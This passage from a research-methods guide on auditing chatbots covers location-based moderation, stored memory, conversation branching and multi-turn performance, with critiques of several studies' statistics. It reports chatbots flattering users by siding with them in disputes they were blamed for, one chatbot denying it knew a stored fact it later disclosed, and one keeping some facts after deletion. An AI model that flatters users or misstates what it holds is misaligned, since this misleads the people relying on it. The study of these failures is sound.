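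The researchers found that Russia's rate was significantly higher than that of every other country except Cuba and Iran. Those three are also the only countries where neither the GPT nor the Gemini models answered. With so many answers, a gap of 3 points is very unlikely to be chance, but a significance test can't show whether it comes from location or from the mix of models. The researchers don't describe adjusting for that mix.

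Location may still have had an effect in Russia. A better test would compare only DeepSeek, Claude and Grok, giving each model the same weight in each of the nine countries where all three answered. DeepSeek alone could be compared across all 12. Lipphardt and colleagues published their answers, so anyone can run both checks.

### Comparing one model across countries

Comparing answers within a single model rules out the mix of models as an explanation. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated more than 50% of its answers to statements about German politics when the queries came from India, about 35% when they came from Germany and about 29% when they came from Brazil. The mix of statements might still explain some of the difference of over 20 points between India and Brazil.

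To save money, the researchers sent only 20 statements about German politics from each country, out of a collection of 56. They chose ten by hand and used those in every country. They drew the other ten at random, in a way meant to use all the statements equally often, so half of the statements may have differed between India and Brazil. If the Indian sample happened to contain more provocative statements, its rate would be higher even if location had no effect.

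We can estimate how large this effect could be. Suppose the moderation rates of individual statements have a standard deviation of *τ*. The average of ten random statements then has a standard error of *τ*/√10. These ten are half of each country's total, and the comparison involves two countries, so the standard error of the difference is

½ × √2 × *τ*/√10 = 0.22*τ*

In the extreme case, where the model either always or never moderates a given statement, *τ* is about 49 points and the standard error is 11. If *τ* is 25 points, the standard error is about 6. The gap between India and Brazil is therefore between two and four standard errors. The paper's *p*-value, below 0.0001, suggests much more certainty. It would be right if the roughly 250 answers from each country were independent, but they are translations of only 20 statements.

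The researchers also highlighted this comparison because it varied so much, out of hundreds of combinations of model and topic, each with many pairs of countries. With so many comparisons, a gap of two standard errors would be unremarkable, though a gap of four would still be fairly impressive. Using only the ten statements used for every country would remove the sampling problem and probably show whether the gap is real.

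The timing of the queries is another possible confound. Data collection took about three months, and the paper doesn't say when the researchers collected each country's data. The model's name included a date, so the model itself should have stayed the same, but Google could have changed the filters around it. If the researchers collected Brazil's data in the first month and India's in the last, such a change would look like an effect of location.

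Averages over many statements are less affected by chance. Across the political statements for all 12 countries, the rates from Germany and Brazil were 38% and 34% above average in relative terms, and all eight models answered in both countries. A real effect of location is therefore more plausible in these two countries than in Russia, although the average includes the four countries with fewer models, and the dates remain a problem.

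### Looking for the cause

Lipphardt (2025), in *Towards a better understanding of under-explored facets of Internet censorship*, tested whether the models themselves react to location. He ran Qwen 2.5 on his institute's servers, where the company's rules can't affect it, and named the user's country in the prompt. The rate of moderation was fairly stable across the 12 countries. He infers that the online models' answers differ between countries because of rules the companies apply by location, not because of the models' training.

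The experiment is a good idea, but it doesn't support such a general conclusion. It used Qwen 2.5, which he hadn't tested from different countries, and another model might react more strongly to a country's name. The results also varied somewhat with the country named. For hate speech, the rate of evasive answers ranged from 51% to 62%. If the mix of models produced much of the variation between countries, companies' rules may explain less of it.

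DeepSeek would be a better model for this test, because the team had it both online and on its own servers. If the online version's answers change with the network location but the local version's don't change when the prompt names the same countries, the company's service is the likely cause. If both change in the same way, the model itself could be the cause.

The results also apply only to the API. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt and colleagues found that Gemini and ChatGPT moderate differently on their websites and through the API. A website can also add location text and search results, which the API requests in this study left out. Location could therefore affect ordinary users more than this study measured, or in a different pattern.

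### Designing a study of location

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot gives different health advice to users in England and India. She should first identify the ways location could affect the advice, since each needs a different comparison.

| Route | What she changes | What she holds constant |
|---|---|---|
| Location text | The country in the location line | Network location, with search off |
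| Web search | Search on or off, in each country | Account settings and question |
| Rules by country | Network location | Everything in the request, with no location text and search off |
| Wording | Local terms, such as "GP" | Network location and location text |

The first and last comparisons work well through the API and don't need a VPN. For web search, she measures how much the gap between the countries grows when search is on. To find the combined effect on ordinary users, she has to use the app from both countries.

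She then crosses location with language by asking every question in English and Hindi from both places. The average effect of location is

½ {[*S*(India, English) − *S*(England, English)] + [*S*(India, Hindi) − *S*(England, Hindi)]}

If the two gaps in square brackets differ, the effect of location depends on the language, and she should report each gap separately. A native speaker should check that the translated questions have the same meaning. Even a good translation may change how formal or medical a question sounds, but this affects both countries equally, so it can't create a gap between them.

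The same models have to answer the same questions in every country. If a company blocks one of the countries, the researcher can drop either that company's models or that country from the comparison, but she shouldn't average whatever results are available. Reporting results for each model and country lets readers see any gaps. Where the right answer depends on the country, as with the rules on urgent referrals, she also needs a separate answer key for each country.

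Researchers should send queries from all locations at the same moment, because 9 a.m. in London and 9 a.m. in Delhi are several hours apart. This matters most for news and anything else that involves web search. If they can't query every country at once, they can alternate between countries in short blocks, so that a change in the chatbot affects all of them.

A study needs at least two connections in each country, ideally on different networks. Differences between their results show how much answers vary for reasons unrelated to the country. One could be an ordinary home connection, since a company may be more suspicious of VPN traffic. The researcher should use the same VPN provider throughout if possible. Lipphardt and colleagues had to use one provider for China, another for Cuba and Iran, and a third for the other nine countries, so part of any difference between these groups could come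 from the provider.

A VPN can also fail to hide where the user really is, or claim a location that it doesn't have. Several checks help:

1. Look up the VPN's network address in an independent database before and after each batch. Lipphardt and colleagues used IPinfo for this because VPN providers are known to misreport locations.
2. Check where the chatbot's company places the connection. It may be wrong, as when Google sent British links to Hannak and colleagues' machines in Virginia. A separate chat with a question such as "What's the weather here?" can reveal a mistake of this kind if search is on.
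3. Test the browser for leaks. It may look up website addresses through the researcher's own internet provider, or reveal her real network address through features meant for video calls.
4. Turn off the browser's location sharing, and set its time zone and language to match the study's design. A browser set to British English and London time is a clue even when the connection comes from Delhi.
5. Set the VPN software to block all traffic if the connection drops. Otherwise the next hundred queries may come from the researcher's office.

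An account's billing address, phone number and memories can also all point to one country. With memory off, the researcher can use each account from both countries in random order, so that differences between accounts aren't mistaken for effects of location. However, this removes some of the signals that a real resident's account would contain. To learn what answers people who live in India receive, she would have to recruit some of them and compare the answers they get with those from her own Indian vantage points.

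## Earlier conversation and stored memory

An account's memory can hold much more than the user's country. It can also change during a study, because the chatbot may store the test questions. A researcher therefore has to control both what the memory contains at the start and what the study adds to it.

### Three forms of the past

The invented runner's message about skipped lunches could reach a later answer in three forms.

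| Form | What the model might read |
|---|---|
| Full earlier conversation | The runner's message and the chatbot's reply, word for word, with the rest of the current chat |
| Retrieved fragment | "I often skip lunch to stay light for races", from an old chat |
| Written summary | "Competitive runner. Restricts food." |

These could lead to different answers about weight loss. The summary makes the habit sound more serious than the runner did, and it leaves out both the reason and the chatbot's earlier advice.

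ChatGPT can draw on all three. OpenAI says a saved memory stays until the user deletes it, but the details ChatGPT remembers from past chats can change over time. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT looks for earlier context only when that is likely to improve the response, so history might change the health answers in a study but not the arithmetic answers. Accounts can also store memories differently, because a newer version of ChatGPT's memory keeps updating a broad summary of the user, while an older one keeps a list of separate facts.

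Anthropic says Claude's memory covers everyday context such as the user's role and projects, and Claude can also search earlier chats. Google's Gemini keeps information between chats too. Memory is on by default in all three, according to *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026), an audit of what five chatbots store.

### Two weeks of conversation from 38 students

A stored history can make a model much more likely to side with the user. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 students at American colleges use the study's chatbot instead of their usual one for two weeks. It ran on GPT 4.1 Mini and kept each student's messages in one continuous conversation. On average, each student sent 90 queries and had a conversation of 34,416 tokens.

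The researchers then took ten disputes from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing posts in which the forum had blamed the poster. In one, a guest brings meat or dairy dishes to a vegan friend's dinner. ChatGPT rewrote each post so that any student could plausibly have sent it, ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?" Five models answered the disputes in four conditions:

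- with no context
- after a student's whole conversation
- with a memory profile of the student, at most 20 sentences long, which a model had written from that conversation
- after a synthetic conversation of the same length as the student's, made by joining unrelated exchanges that ChatGPT had generated

A reply counted as sycophantic if GPT-4o judged that it didn't suggest the user had done anything wrong. The table shows the rate of sycophantic replies with no context and the percentage-point change from that rate in each of the other conditions. An asterisk marks changes that were not statistically significant.

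| Model | No context | Synthetic conversation | Student's conversation | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9.2 | +11.7 | +45.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | −0.6* | +2.1* | +32.7 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5.3 | +4.5 | +16.4 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | −8.8 | +4.9* | +2.8* |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15.2 | +24.7 | −6.3* |

The paper reports these changes as percentages, such as "+45%", but they are percentage points, because they come from a linear regression on an outcome that is either 0 or 1. The estimate for Gemini is therefore a rise from 30% to about 75%, whereas a relative increase of 45% would take it only to about 44%.

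The changes for student conversations and memory profiles are also not averages over all 38 students. The regression has separate terms for men and for liberals, so its main coefficient describes students who were neither. Half the students were men, 17 were liberal and 6 were both. For GPT 5.1 with a memory profile, the average change is therefore

2.8 + 2.6 × 19/38 + 5.8 × 17/38 − 5.0 × 6/38 = 5.9 points

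In a second regression in the appendix, which combines all the conditions, this change is 5.8 points and significant. So GPT 5.1 probably did become slightly more agreeable with a memory profile. Combining the conditions also lowers Gemini's change from 45 points to 42.

The memory profiles may have had such large effects partly because they came with an instruction to use the user's personality traits in forming the response. The full conversations came without that instruction. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that such instructions may matter more than the user's details. Sending the same instruction with a profile of irrelevant facts would show how much of the 45 points the instruction explains.

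There is also less evidence that the judge, GPT-4o, was reliable on replies that used memory profiles, which produced the largest effects. Its verdicts matched the majority of three human raters on 81.5% of 300 replies, but according to the appendix, those replies came only from the conditions with no context and with a student's conversation.

### Separating length from the user

The synthetic conversations contained nothing about the students, yet they made three of the five models more agreeable. With *S* as the rate of sycophantic replies, the total effect of a student's conversation splits into two parts:

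*S*(student) − *S*(none) = [*S*(synthetic) − *S*(none)] + [*S*(student) − *S*(synthetic)]

The first bracket is the effect of having a long, unrelated text before the question. The second is the effect of replacing that text with the student's own conversation.

| Model | Total | Long unrelated text | Student's own content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +11.7 | +9.2 | +2.5 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | +4.5 | +5.3 | −0.8 |
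| GPT 5.1 | +4.9 | −8.8 | +13.7 |

Without the synthetic conversations, a researcher would have put Gemini's 11.7 points down to personalisation, when most of the change also occurred with text from no real user. GPT 5.1 shows the opposite danger. Its total change was small enough to be chance, but only because two larger effects nearly cancelled out. (Averaged over all the students, the last figure is about 11 points.)

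Neither bracket isolates a single cause. The first includes the effect of having any earlier turns at all, as well as their length. The second includes topic and tone as well as anything personal, because the synthetic conversations were about facts and writing tasks, while the students also asked about stress, money and health. A researcher could study length itself by using 2,000, 10,000 and 50,000 tokens of the same kind of text. To study the personal details, she would need placebo versions of the conversations, matched in length.

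Llama is missing from the second table because some long contexts made it produce nonsense, such as answering a request for advice with "You are Llama 4". The researchers excluded those contexts, which were 55% of the synthetic ones and 38% of the students' own. Llama's two figures therefore come from different sets of contexts, so subtracting one from the other could mislead.

### What 38 students can show

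Thirty-eight histories are enough to estimate a large average effect, because each one produced 30 replies, three for each dispute. The standard error of Gemini's 45-point effect is only 2.7 points.

Jain and colleagues' study is too small to show which users are most affected. It found no significant differences by gender or politics, but it could have missed a substantial gender gap. The difference between men and other students in Claude's response to a memory profile had a standard error of 4.7 points, so with 80% power the study could detect only a difference of about 13 points or more. The study is also too small to show which topics in a history make a model more agreeable.

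The regression treats the ten disputes as fixed, so the margins of error apply only to these ten and not to disputes in general. Another limit is that GPT 4.1 Mini wrote the chatbot's side of every history, so Gemini and Claude read earlier replies in another model's style.

### Political views

The students also rated how similar a model's explanations of ten political topics, such as immigration and taxes, were to their own views, on a four-point scale from "very dissimilar" to "very similar". For each topic they saw one explanation written with their conversation as context and one written without it. On average, including the conversation made no significant difference to the ratings for either model tested, Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT 4.1 Mini.

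The ratings rose only when the model could infer the student's politics. Students rated how accurately the model guessed their views. Compared with no guess, a "very accurate" guess was associated with a rise of about 0.4 points for Claude and 0.25 for GPT 4.1 Mini.

This could be partly an artefact. A student whose views are close to the model's usual position will probably find its guess accurate and both of its explanations agreeable, even if the conversation changed nothing. The regression doesn't control for how students rated the explanations written without context, so its estimate of the conversation's effect may include this existing agreement. A safer analysis would subtract each student's rating without context from their rating with it, then compare the difference with the accuracy of the guess.

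In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) studied ChatGPT's own memory. They gave ChatGPT-4o four opinions typical of either Republican or Democratic voters, on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes, without naming a party. They put the opinions either in memory or in the *custom instructions*, where users write standing preferences. They then asked eight questions on other subjects and compared the answers with those from an account with no stored opinions.

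They found that the stored opinions had little or no effect on the answers to several questions. The choice of news stories showed no relation to the opinions, the science news was mostly the same for everyone, and the answers about the effects of climate change were similar. With the opinions in memory, all the answers described voter registration as necessary.

Questions that asked for proposals gave different results. When asked for three ways to improve the world, ChatGPT suggested church programmes and secure borders with Republican custom instructions, and universal education and action on climate change with Democratic ones. Chance seems unlikely to explain an answer as odd as border security. But the researchers collected only one answer per condition for most questions, so they couldn't measure how much answers vary under the same conditions. When they repeated the news question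 on another day, the same set-up mostly produced different stories.

They also measured how many distinct words two answers shared, using the Jaccard index.

| Answers compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| No opinions and Democratic instructions | 0.32 |
| No opinions and Republican instructions | 0.26 |
| Democratic memory and Democratic instructions | 0.30 |
| Republican memory and Republican instructions | 0.23 |
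| Democratic memory and Republican memory | 0.24 |

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu read the first two rows as support for the view that ChatGPT leans left. The last two rows are a reason for caution, because the two Republican versions were no more alike than the Republican and Democratic ones. Word overlap also depends on length and layout. If one answer has 60 distinct words and another 150, their similarity can't exceed 0.4, even if the longer one contains every word of the shorter. ChatGPT sometimes wrote short paragraphs for the account with Republican memories where it used headings and bullet points for the others, possibly because OpenAI introduced a new style to the accounts at different times.

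A stronger version of this study would collect perhaps 20 answers per condition from several accounts, including some with no stored opinions. Someone who didn't know each answer's condition would then sort them.

### Getting a fact into memory

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu had trouble getting ChatGPT to save the memories. They repeated the four statements up to ten times, and it saved nothing. Discussing the issues worked better, but unpredictably. ChatGPT saved support for abortion rights after eight messages, and then support for diversity programmes after one message. It had still not saved opposition to diversity programmes after 20 messages or concern about vaccination after ten, so the researchers told it to remember both.

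The two accounts differed in more than the opinions expressed in them. In the Republican account's history, ChatGPT had argued against the user in its replies to about 30 messages, and it may draw on past chats as well as saved memories. The Democratic account had a long saved paragraph on abortion that went well beyond the original statement. A researcher can reduce such differences by wording the request the same way for every persona, such as "Remember that I support gun control". She should then copy out what the chatbot stored and delete the chat containing the request.

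### Finding out what a chatbot has stored

OpenAI says that the page listing an account's memories may omit details, and that the list of sources below an answer may not show everything that shaped the answer.

Jarin and colleagues measured this gap in June and July 2026, using free accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika. The companies' APIs have no long-term memory, so the researchers wrote software that operated the websites through a browser. After a person logged in and passed the security checks, the software opened chats, sent messages and recorded the replies.

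The researchers invented two users with about 83 personal facts each and mentioned the facts in ordinary conversations, such as requests for help with an email. They chose unusual facts that a chatbot would be unlikely to guess. They then deleted the chats, kept the stored memory, and looked for the facts in three ways.

| Chatbot | On the memory page | In reply to "What do you remember about me?" | In reply to a question about each fact |
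|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 31% | 71% |
| Gemini | 0% | 17% | 30% |
| Copilot | 0% | 18% | 35% |
| Claude | 25% | 6% | 25% |

An empty memory page is therefore weak evidence that nothing is stored, at least for the first three chatbots. Asking the chatbot directly can also miss stored information. When asked for one user's date of birth, Copilot replied that it did not know it, but gave the date in response to a differently worded prompt.

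Deleting both the chats and the stored memory didn't always work either. The researchers waited 48 hours after deleting them, because the companies warn of delays, and then asked about each fact again. ChatGPT's replies were still correct 26.7% of the time, compared with 0.6% for Claude and 0% for Gemini.

Some of ChatGPT's 26.7% may be lucky guesses, because facts such as gender or marital status have few possible values. A control account that had never received the facts would have shown how often a chatbot guesses right, but the paper's main text doesn't describe one. Guessing doesn't explain rarer details well, though, such as a history of ulcerative colitis. A researcher who needs a clean account is better off opening a new one than trying to clear an old one.

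### Turning memory off

The companies' switches do different things, and a researcher can easily choose the wrong one.

| Choice | What it removes | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| New account with memory off | Past chats, stored facts and custom instructions | Location, subscription, and earlier turns if she doesn't start a new chat |
| Unpersonalised temporary chat in ChatGPT | Memory, custom instructions and plugins | Location, subscription and limited safety information |
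| Incognito chat in Claude | Stored memory | Location, subscription and possibly standing preferences |
| Memory off in a used account | The use of stored facts | Custom instructions, and old chats that can create new memories later |

A temporary chat in ChatGPT is no longer always free of stored information about the user. Notebookcheck reported that users have been able to choose a personalised version since 27 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, this version can use memories, custom instructions and plugins, while the unpersonalised version uses none of them. The user has to choose before sending the first message.

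Neither version creates memories unless the user saves the chat, so a researcher can compare the two to measure the effect of a history without changing the account's memory. Questions asked in ordinary chats could add to it. The switch controls memory, custom instructions and plugins together, so to measure memory alone, she should also empty the custom instructions and disconnect any plugins.

Turning memory off temporarily has different consequences in ChatGPT and Claude. If a user turns ChatGPT's memory back on, ChatGPT may create memories from any chats still in the account, including those held while memory was off. Anthropic states that conversations held while Claude's memory is set to "pause" don't enter memory afterwards. "Reset" deletes Claude's memories permanently. In an incognito chat, Claude neither uses existing memory nor adds to it, according to Anthropic.

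Even with memory and personalisation off, ChatGPT may use limited details from earlier conversations in rare, high-risk situations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the company's work on recognising risk that emerges over time. A study of suicide or self-harm should therefore not rely on temporary chats in an account already used to ask such questions. ChatGPT may also use the name on the account when the chat-history setting is on. If a researcher called Emily simulates a user called Tyrone from her own account, the model could receive both names.

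### Using real histories

A researcher can include real histories without paying for a field evaluation by collecting conversations from volunteers and putting them before her questions through the API, as Jain and colleagues did. This gives her control over the model and as many repeats as she can afford. However, the API doesn't offer the company's own method of choosing what to remember. The memory profiles in that study came from a published prompt, so a company's real system could have a larger or smaller effect.

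Researchers can also type a volunteer's messages into a new account and let the chatbot build its own memory. The chatbot will write new replies, so the volunteer's later messages may no longer fit the conversation. It also may not save the same facts each time. Entering the same messages into two accounts per volunteer would show how much the stored memories differ by chance.

Volunteers should be able to remove messages before anyone else reads them. In Jain and colleagues' study, six students removed 14 messages in total. Losing even a few messages could matter if they are about the health or relationship problems the researcher wants to ask about.

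### When one test question changes the next

Many test questions are in the first person, and a chatbot may treat their details as facts about the user. After a tester enters "I have had unexplained weight loss", ChatGPT might store that the user is losing weight. If the tester then asks whether a low-calorie diet is safe, the answer may contain a warning that a user without that stored memory would not get.

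Small risks of this kind add up. If each question had a 2% chance (an invented figure) of altering any given later answer, the 30th question in an account would have a 44% chance (1 − 0.98²⁹) of getting an altered answer. Waiting between questions, which worked for Google searches, won't help if the memory is permanent.

The wording of a question can make a chatbot more likely to store facts in memory. When Jarin and colleagues pasted in text that happened to contain words such as "remember", the share of facts stored rose from 40% to 65% for Copilot and from 31% to 47% for Claude. Emails or notes included in test questions should not contain such words.

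The simplest protection is to use chats that don't write to memory. If the study needs ordinary chats with memory on, each condition should have its own accounts, ideally with only one question per account. Several checks can show whether the protection works:

1. **Plant an unusual fact.** On a spare account with the same settings as the study accounts, mention in one chat that your tortoise is called Bartholomew. Two days later, open a new chat and ask for the tortoise's name, then ask for a short poem about your pet. Send both requests from an account that never heard of the tortoise too. Don't do this on the study accounts until the end, because the check itself could enter memory.
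2. **Randomise the order of the questions.** If memory has no effect, a question should get the same average score whether it comes early or late. Testing one particular pair of questions takes far more data. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in diet warnings after the weight-loss question would take about 385 accounts in each order.
3. **Repeat a marker question.** Ask the same question at the start and end of the study, both in the busy accounts and in similar accounts that did nothing in between. A model update should change the answers in both groups. If only the busy accounts change by more than the noise floor, the test questions have probably affected them.

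The marker question should be one whose answer the stored facts could plausibly influence. For a study of health advice, "What should I have for dinner?" would work much better than "What is 7 × 8?"

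## Changing something in the middle of a conversation

Users often mention something important, such as their age or a new symptom, only after several turns. They may also object to an answer or change the subject. Asking the same question before and after such a change doesn't isolate its effect. The extra turns can also change the answer, whatever they were about, and the model may simply stick to its first answer, which is now part of its input.

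Unlike stored memories, the earlier turns of a conversation normally all reach the model, and a researcher using the API can read, copy and edit them in full.

### Branching a saved conversation

The remedy is to save a conversation, continue several copies of it with different messages, and compare the replies. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, define the effect of a message in this way, as the average of

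*Y*(*h*, *m*) − *Y*(*h*, *m*′)

where *h* is the conversation so far, *m* and *m*′ are two possible next messages, and *Y* is the outcome. They write about how conversations with a chatbot affect people, which is harder to study because nobody can have the same conversation twice. In their example, a therapist calms down a chatbot that has instructions to be rude, while an internet troll provokes it. The amount of rudeness each person meets therefore depends on who they are. When the chatbot is the subject of the study, the researcher can keep *h* exactly the same.

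Suppose a user in England has lost 6% of her weight in six months for no known reason. At turn 1 she asks whether she needs urgent tests, and the next four turns are about sleep and exercise. The researcher saves the conversation after turn 5 and repeats the question about tests at turn 6. The percentages are invented averages over many such conversations.

| Earlier turns in the input | Message | Replies that recommend urgent tests |
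|---|---|---|
| None (turn 1) | The facts without her age, then "Do I need urgent tests?" | 10% |
| Turns 1–5 | "Do I need urgent tests?" | 18% |
| Turns 1–5 | "I'm in the kitchen, by the way. Do I need urgent tests?" | 20% |
| Turns 1–5 | "I'm 64 years old, by the way. Do I need urgent tests?" | 45% |
| None (new conversation) | All the facts, including her age, then the question | 60% |

A before-and-after comparison gives an effect of 35 points (45 − 10), but only 25 of these come from her age. Another 8 come from the earlier turns and 2 from adding a remark of any kind. Only the last row shows that the earlier conversation is holding the rate down. When the chatbot gets the same facts all at once, it recommends urgent tests 15 points more often.

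As with sentence templates, a study needs many different saved conversations, not many copies of one. If the effect of age varies between conversations with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the average effect can't fall below 2.8 points with 50 conversations, however many times each one is copied.

The neutral turn depends on the change:

| Change | Example | Neutral turn | Should the answer change? |
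|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | "I'm 64 years old" | A detail with no bearing on the question | Only if the right answer depends on it |
| Objection | "I don't think that's right" | "Could you go over that again?" | Not if the first answer was right and the user gives no new argument |
| New topic | A question about pensions after a chat about illness | The same question after a chat about something else | Usually not |
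| New fact | "I've also started coughing" | A fact about something irrelevant | Yes, if the fact matters |

When the user adds a new fact, the most useful comparison is often a fresh conversation in which the user states everything at once. When the user objects to an answer, the researcher should branch separately from conversations where the first answer was right and from those where it was wrong, because a chatbot that gives in to every objection would look bad in the first group and good in the second.

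### Two branches from 482 conversations

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, studied conversations between nine chatbot models and *simulated users*, played by a second model, who had a psychiatric vulnerability such as mania or insecure attachment. Another model scored each reply from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). If a reply scored at least 7, the researchers branched the conversation at the first such reply and tried two changes there. They reported 482 branched conversations.

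In one experiment, they replaced the user's message just before the bad reply with a calmer version and had the chatbot answer again. In the other, they replaced the bad reply itself with a safer one and continued the conversation. Both changes made the chatbot's next reply less concerning. After the second change, scores stayed about 0.4 points lower over the following five turns, with no significant sign of the gap closing. Judging by the test statistics, changing the user's message had about four times as large an effect on the next reply as changing the chatbot's reply, relative to how much the effects varied.

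The researchers also generated new replies in the branches they left unchanged. They had picked these moments for their high scores, but some of those replies were probably bad luck, and a second attempt would tend to score lower even after exactly the same messages. If they had compared the edited branch with the original recording, they would have credited the edit with that improvement.

Some of the gap could come from a change of style. A third branch, in which a model rewrote the bad reply but kept its meaning, would have helped to check this. The scoring model was also given the earlier part of each branch, so it may have scored the same reply more leniently after a safer conversation.

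### Asking in sequence or afresh

Many studies ask their questions one after another in the same chat because it is quicker. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects answers to a personality questionnaire. They gave seven models 120 statements, such as "You worry about things", with five possible answers from "very accurate" to "very inaccurate". They presented each statement once in a fresh conversation and once with all the earlier statements and answers in the input.

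Asking in sequence usually made the answers more consistent. When the researchers changed the order of the five options, GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer every time to 45% of the questions when each was asked in a new conversation, and to 91% when they were asked in sequence. But the personality scores of both GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo differed sharply between the two methods, so consistent answers are not enough to show that the test is reliable.

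The models chose the middle option, "neither accurate nor inaccurate", for only two or three of the 120 statements. The researchers then falsified the history to show it as the answer to every earlier question. With that history, the two GPT models chose it 30 to 35 times, and Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B switched to it completely.

These models are old, and the test doesn't show why the answers changed. A long run of the same letter is an easy pattern to continue, whatever the letter means. A better test of whether models stick to views they seem to have expressed would use false answers that describe a consistent but different personality, with the letters mixed.

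The order of the questions can matter too, as it does for people. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) found that swapping two questions in a poll about Bill Clinton and Al Gore moved the rates of agreement by up to eight points. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), Gemini played 1,144 Korean survey respondents and answered 36 questions in a single request. It took the survey three times in the usual order and once in a random order for each respondent. Between runs in the usual order, up to 14% of respondents changed their answer to a question, which is the noise floor for this comparison. Up to 32% did so when the order was random.

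The same problem arises when a model grades text. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a model rated a business proposal on ten criteria, and many of the ratings differed significantly depending on whether it received the criteria together or one at a time. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) found signs that order effects differ between models, releases of a model and system prompts, so a researcher cannot measure the effect of order once and keep applying the same correction.

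Asking each question in a fresh conversation is therefore the safer default. If a study is about sequences, the effect of question A on question B is

*S*(B after A) − *S*(B after a neutral question)

and the researcher should randomise the order of the remaining questions. She should also count each conversation, not each answer, as one observation.

### When the facts arrive one at a time

A user who adds facts gradually may get a worse answer than one who states them all at once. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) split up 600 tasks, including programming problems, database queries and school mathematics. In one task, a simulated user first asks how long it will be until Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Over the next turns, the user adds that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60 and that two melt every 15 minutes.

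The 15 models scored 39% lower on average when the pieces came one per turn than when the whole task came in one message. To check that splitting the tasks hadn't lost information, the researchers also sent all the pieces as a list in a single message, and the scores were 95% as high as for the original wording. With two models, they tried a further version in which the user repeated all the pieces at the end. These are the average scores on four of the six kinds of task:

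| How the user gave the task | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All the pieces, one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per turn, then all of them again | 76.6 | 66.5 |

The second and fourth rows come close to a branching design, because the last message contains the same information in both. GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower when a conversation came before that message. The true harm is probably larger, because the models in the fourth row had several chances to answer and the conversation ended as soon as they got it right. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to guess at a full solution before they had all the facts, then relied too much on that guess.

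Most of the loss came from inconsistency. The researchers ran ten conversations for each task and compared the model's best results with its worst. When the pieces came one per turn, the best results fell by only 16%, but the gap between best and worst more than doubled. Even with the temperature at zero for both the model and the simulated user, the gap for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini was around 30 points, compared with 3 to 7 points for a single message. A noise floor measured with single questions will therefore be far too low for a study of conversations.

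Newer models still have the problem. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with five models. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points and Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, compared with 19.3 for the much older GPT-4o. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a similar loss on questions that require combining several facts, even when the model could look up documents. The problem may not be permanent, though. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes training that raised the score of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from 45% to 72% on tasks that arrive in pieces.

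Li and colleagues also tested how much the models' own earlier replies lowered their scores. They replayed 2,973 of the conversations with the same user messages but replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged". The average score rose by only 2.7 points, but scores rose by 22 points on tasks that involve calling other software and fell by 13 on programming, where the earlier drafts were evidently useful. To check whether the shorter history explained the result, they repeated "Acknowledged" until it matched the length of each original reply. They compared the two versions in 264 conversations and found almost identical gains of 6.9 and 6.8 points.

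On the tasks with a right-or-wrong answer, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these outcomes would have changed in a plain rerun, so the replacement didn't cause all 303 new successes. To check this, the researchers took 40 conversations with one model, Qwen3-14B, replaced a single reply at a time, and compared the outcome with a new run of the unedited conversation. The edit improved 57 of 219 outcomes, worsened 35 and left 127 unchanged. Earlier replies therefore affect later ones, but a researcher can't assume that removing them will help.

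Scores can also fall over a conversation because the questions change. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real exchanges in which patients asked follow-up questions, and GPT-5's score fell from 75 on the first question to 59 on the third, but the third question may well be harder. The number of exchanges also drops from 238 at the third question to 40 at the sixth, so the later averages cover only the patients who kept asking. Putting each follow-up question in a fresh conversation, with the necessary background written into it, would show how much of the fall came from the conversation.

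### Do a model's opinions drift?

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models to take a side on a question, gave them a task, and then asked again. In some tests, another model argued with them for up to ten rounds about moral dilemmas or whether to answer a risky request. In others, the models read long political texts or researched a political topic online. The table shows how often the second answer differed from the first.

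| | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| Grok 4 | Not tested | Not tested | 27.2% | 10.8% |

This before-and-after design has no neutral conversation of the same length for comparison, so its results need careful interpretation. A model that takes one side 90% of the time will give different answers to the same question asked twice 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), even with nothing in between. That alone could produce Claude's figure for reading. GPT-5's figure is harder to explain by chance, because its answers to the same kind of question hardly changed after the research task.

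The choice of questions may have raised the figures for debate and persuasion. Geng and colleagues chose risky requests that one model had accepted and another had refused. Models are likely to answer such requests inconsistently, and some of the answers would have changed on a second attempt even without debate or persuasion.

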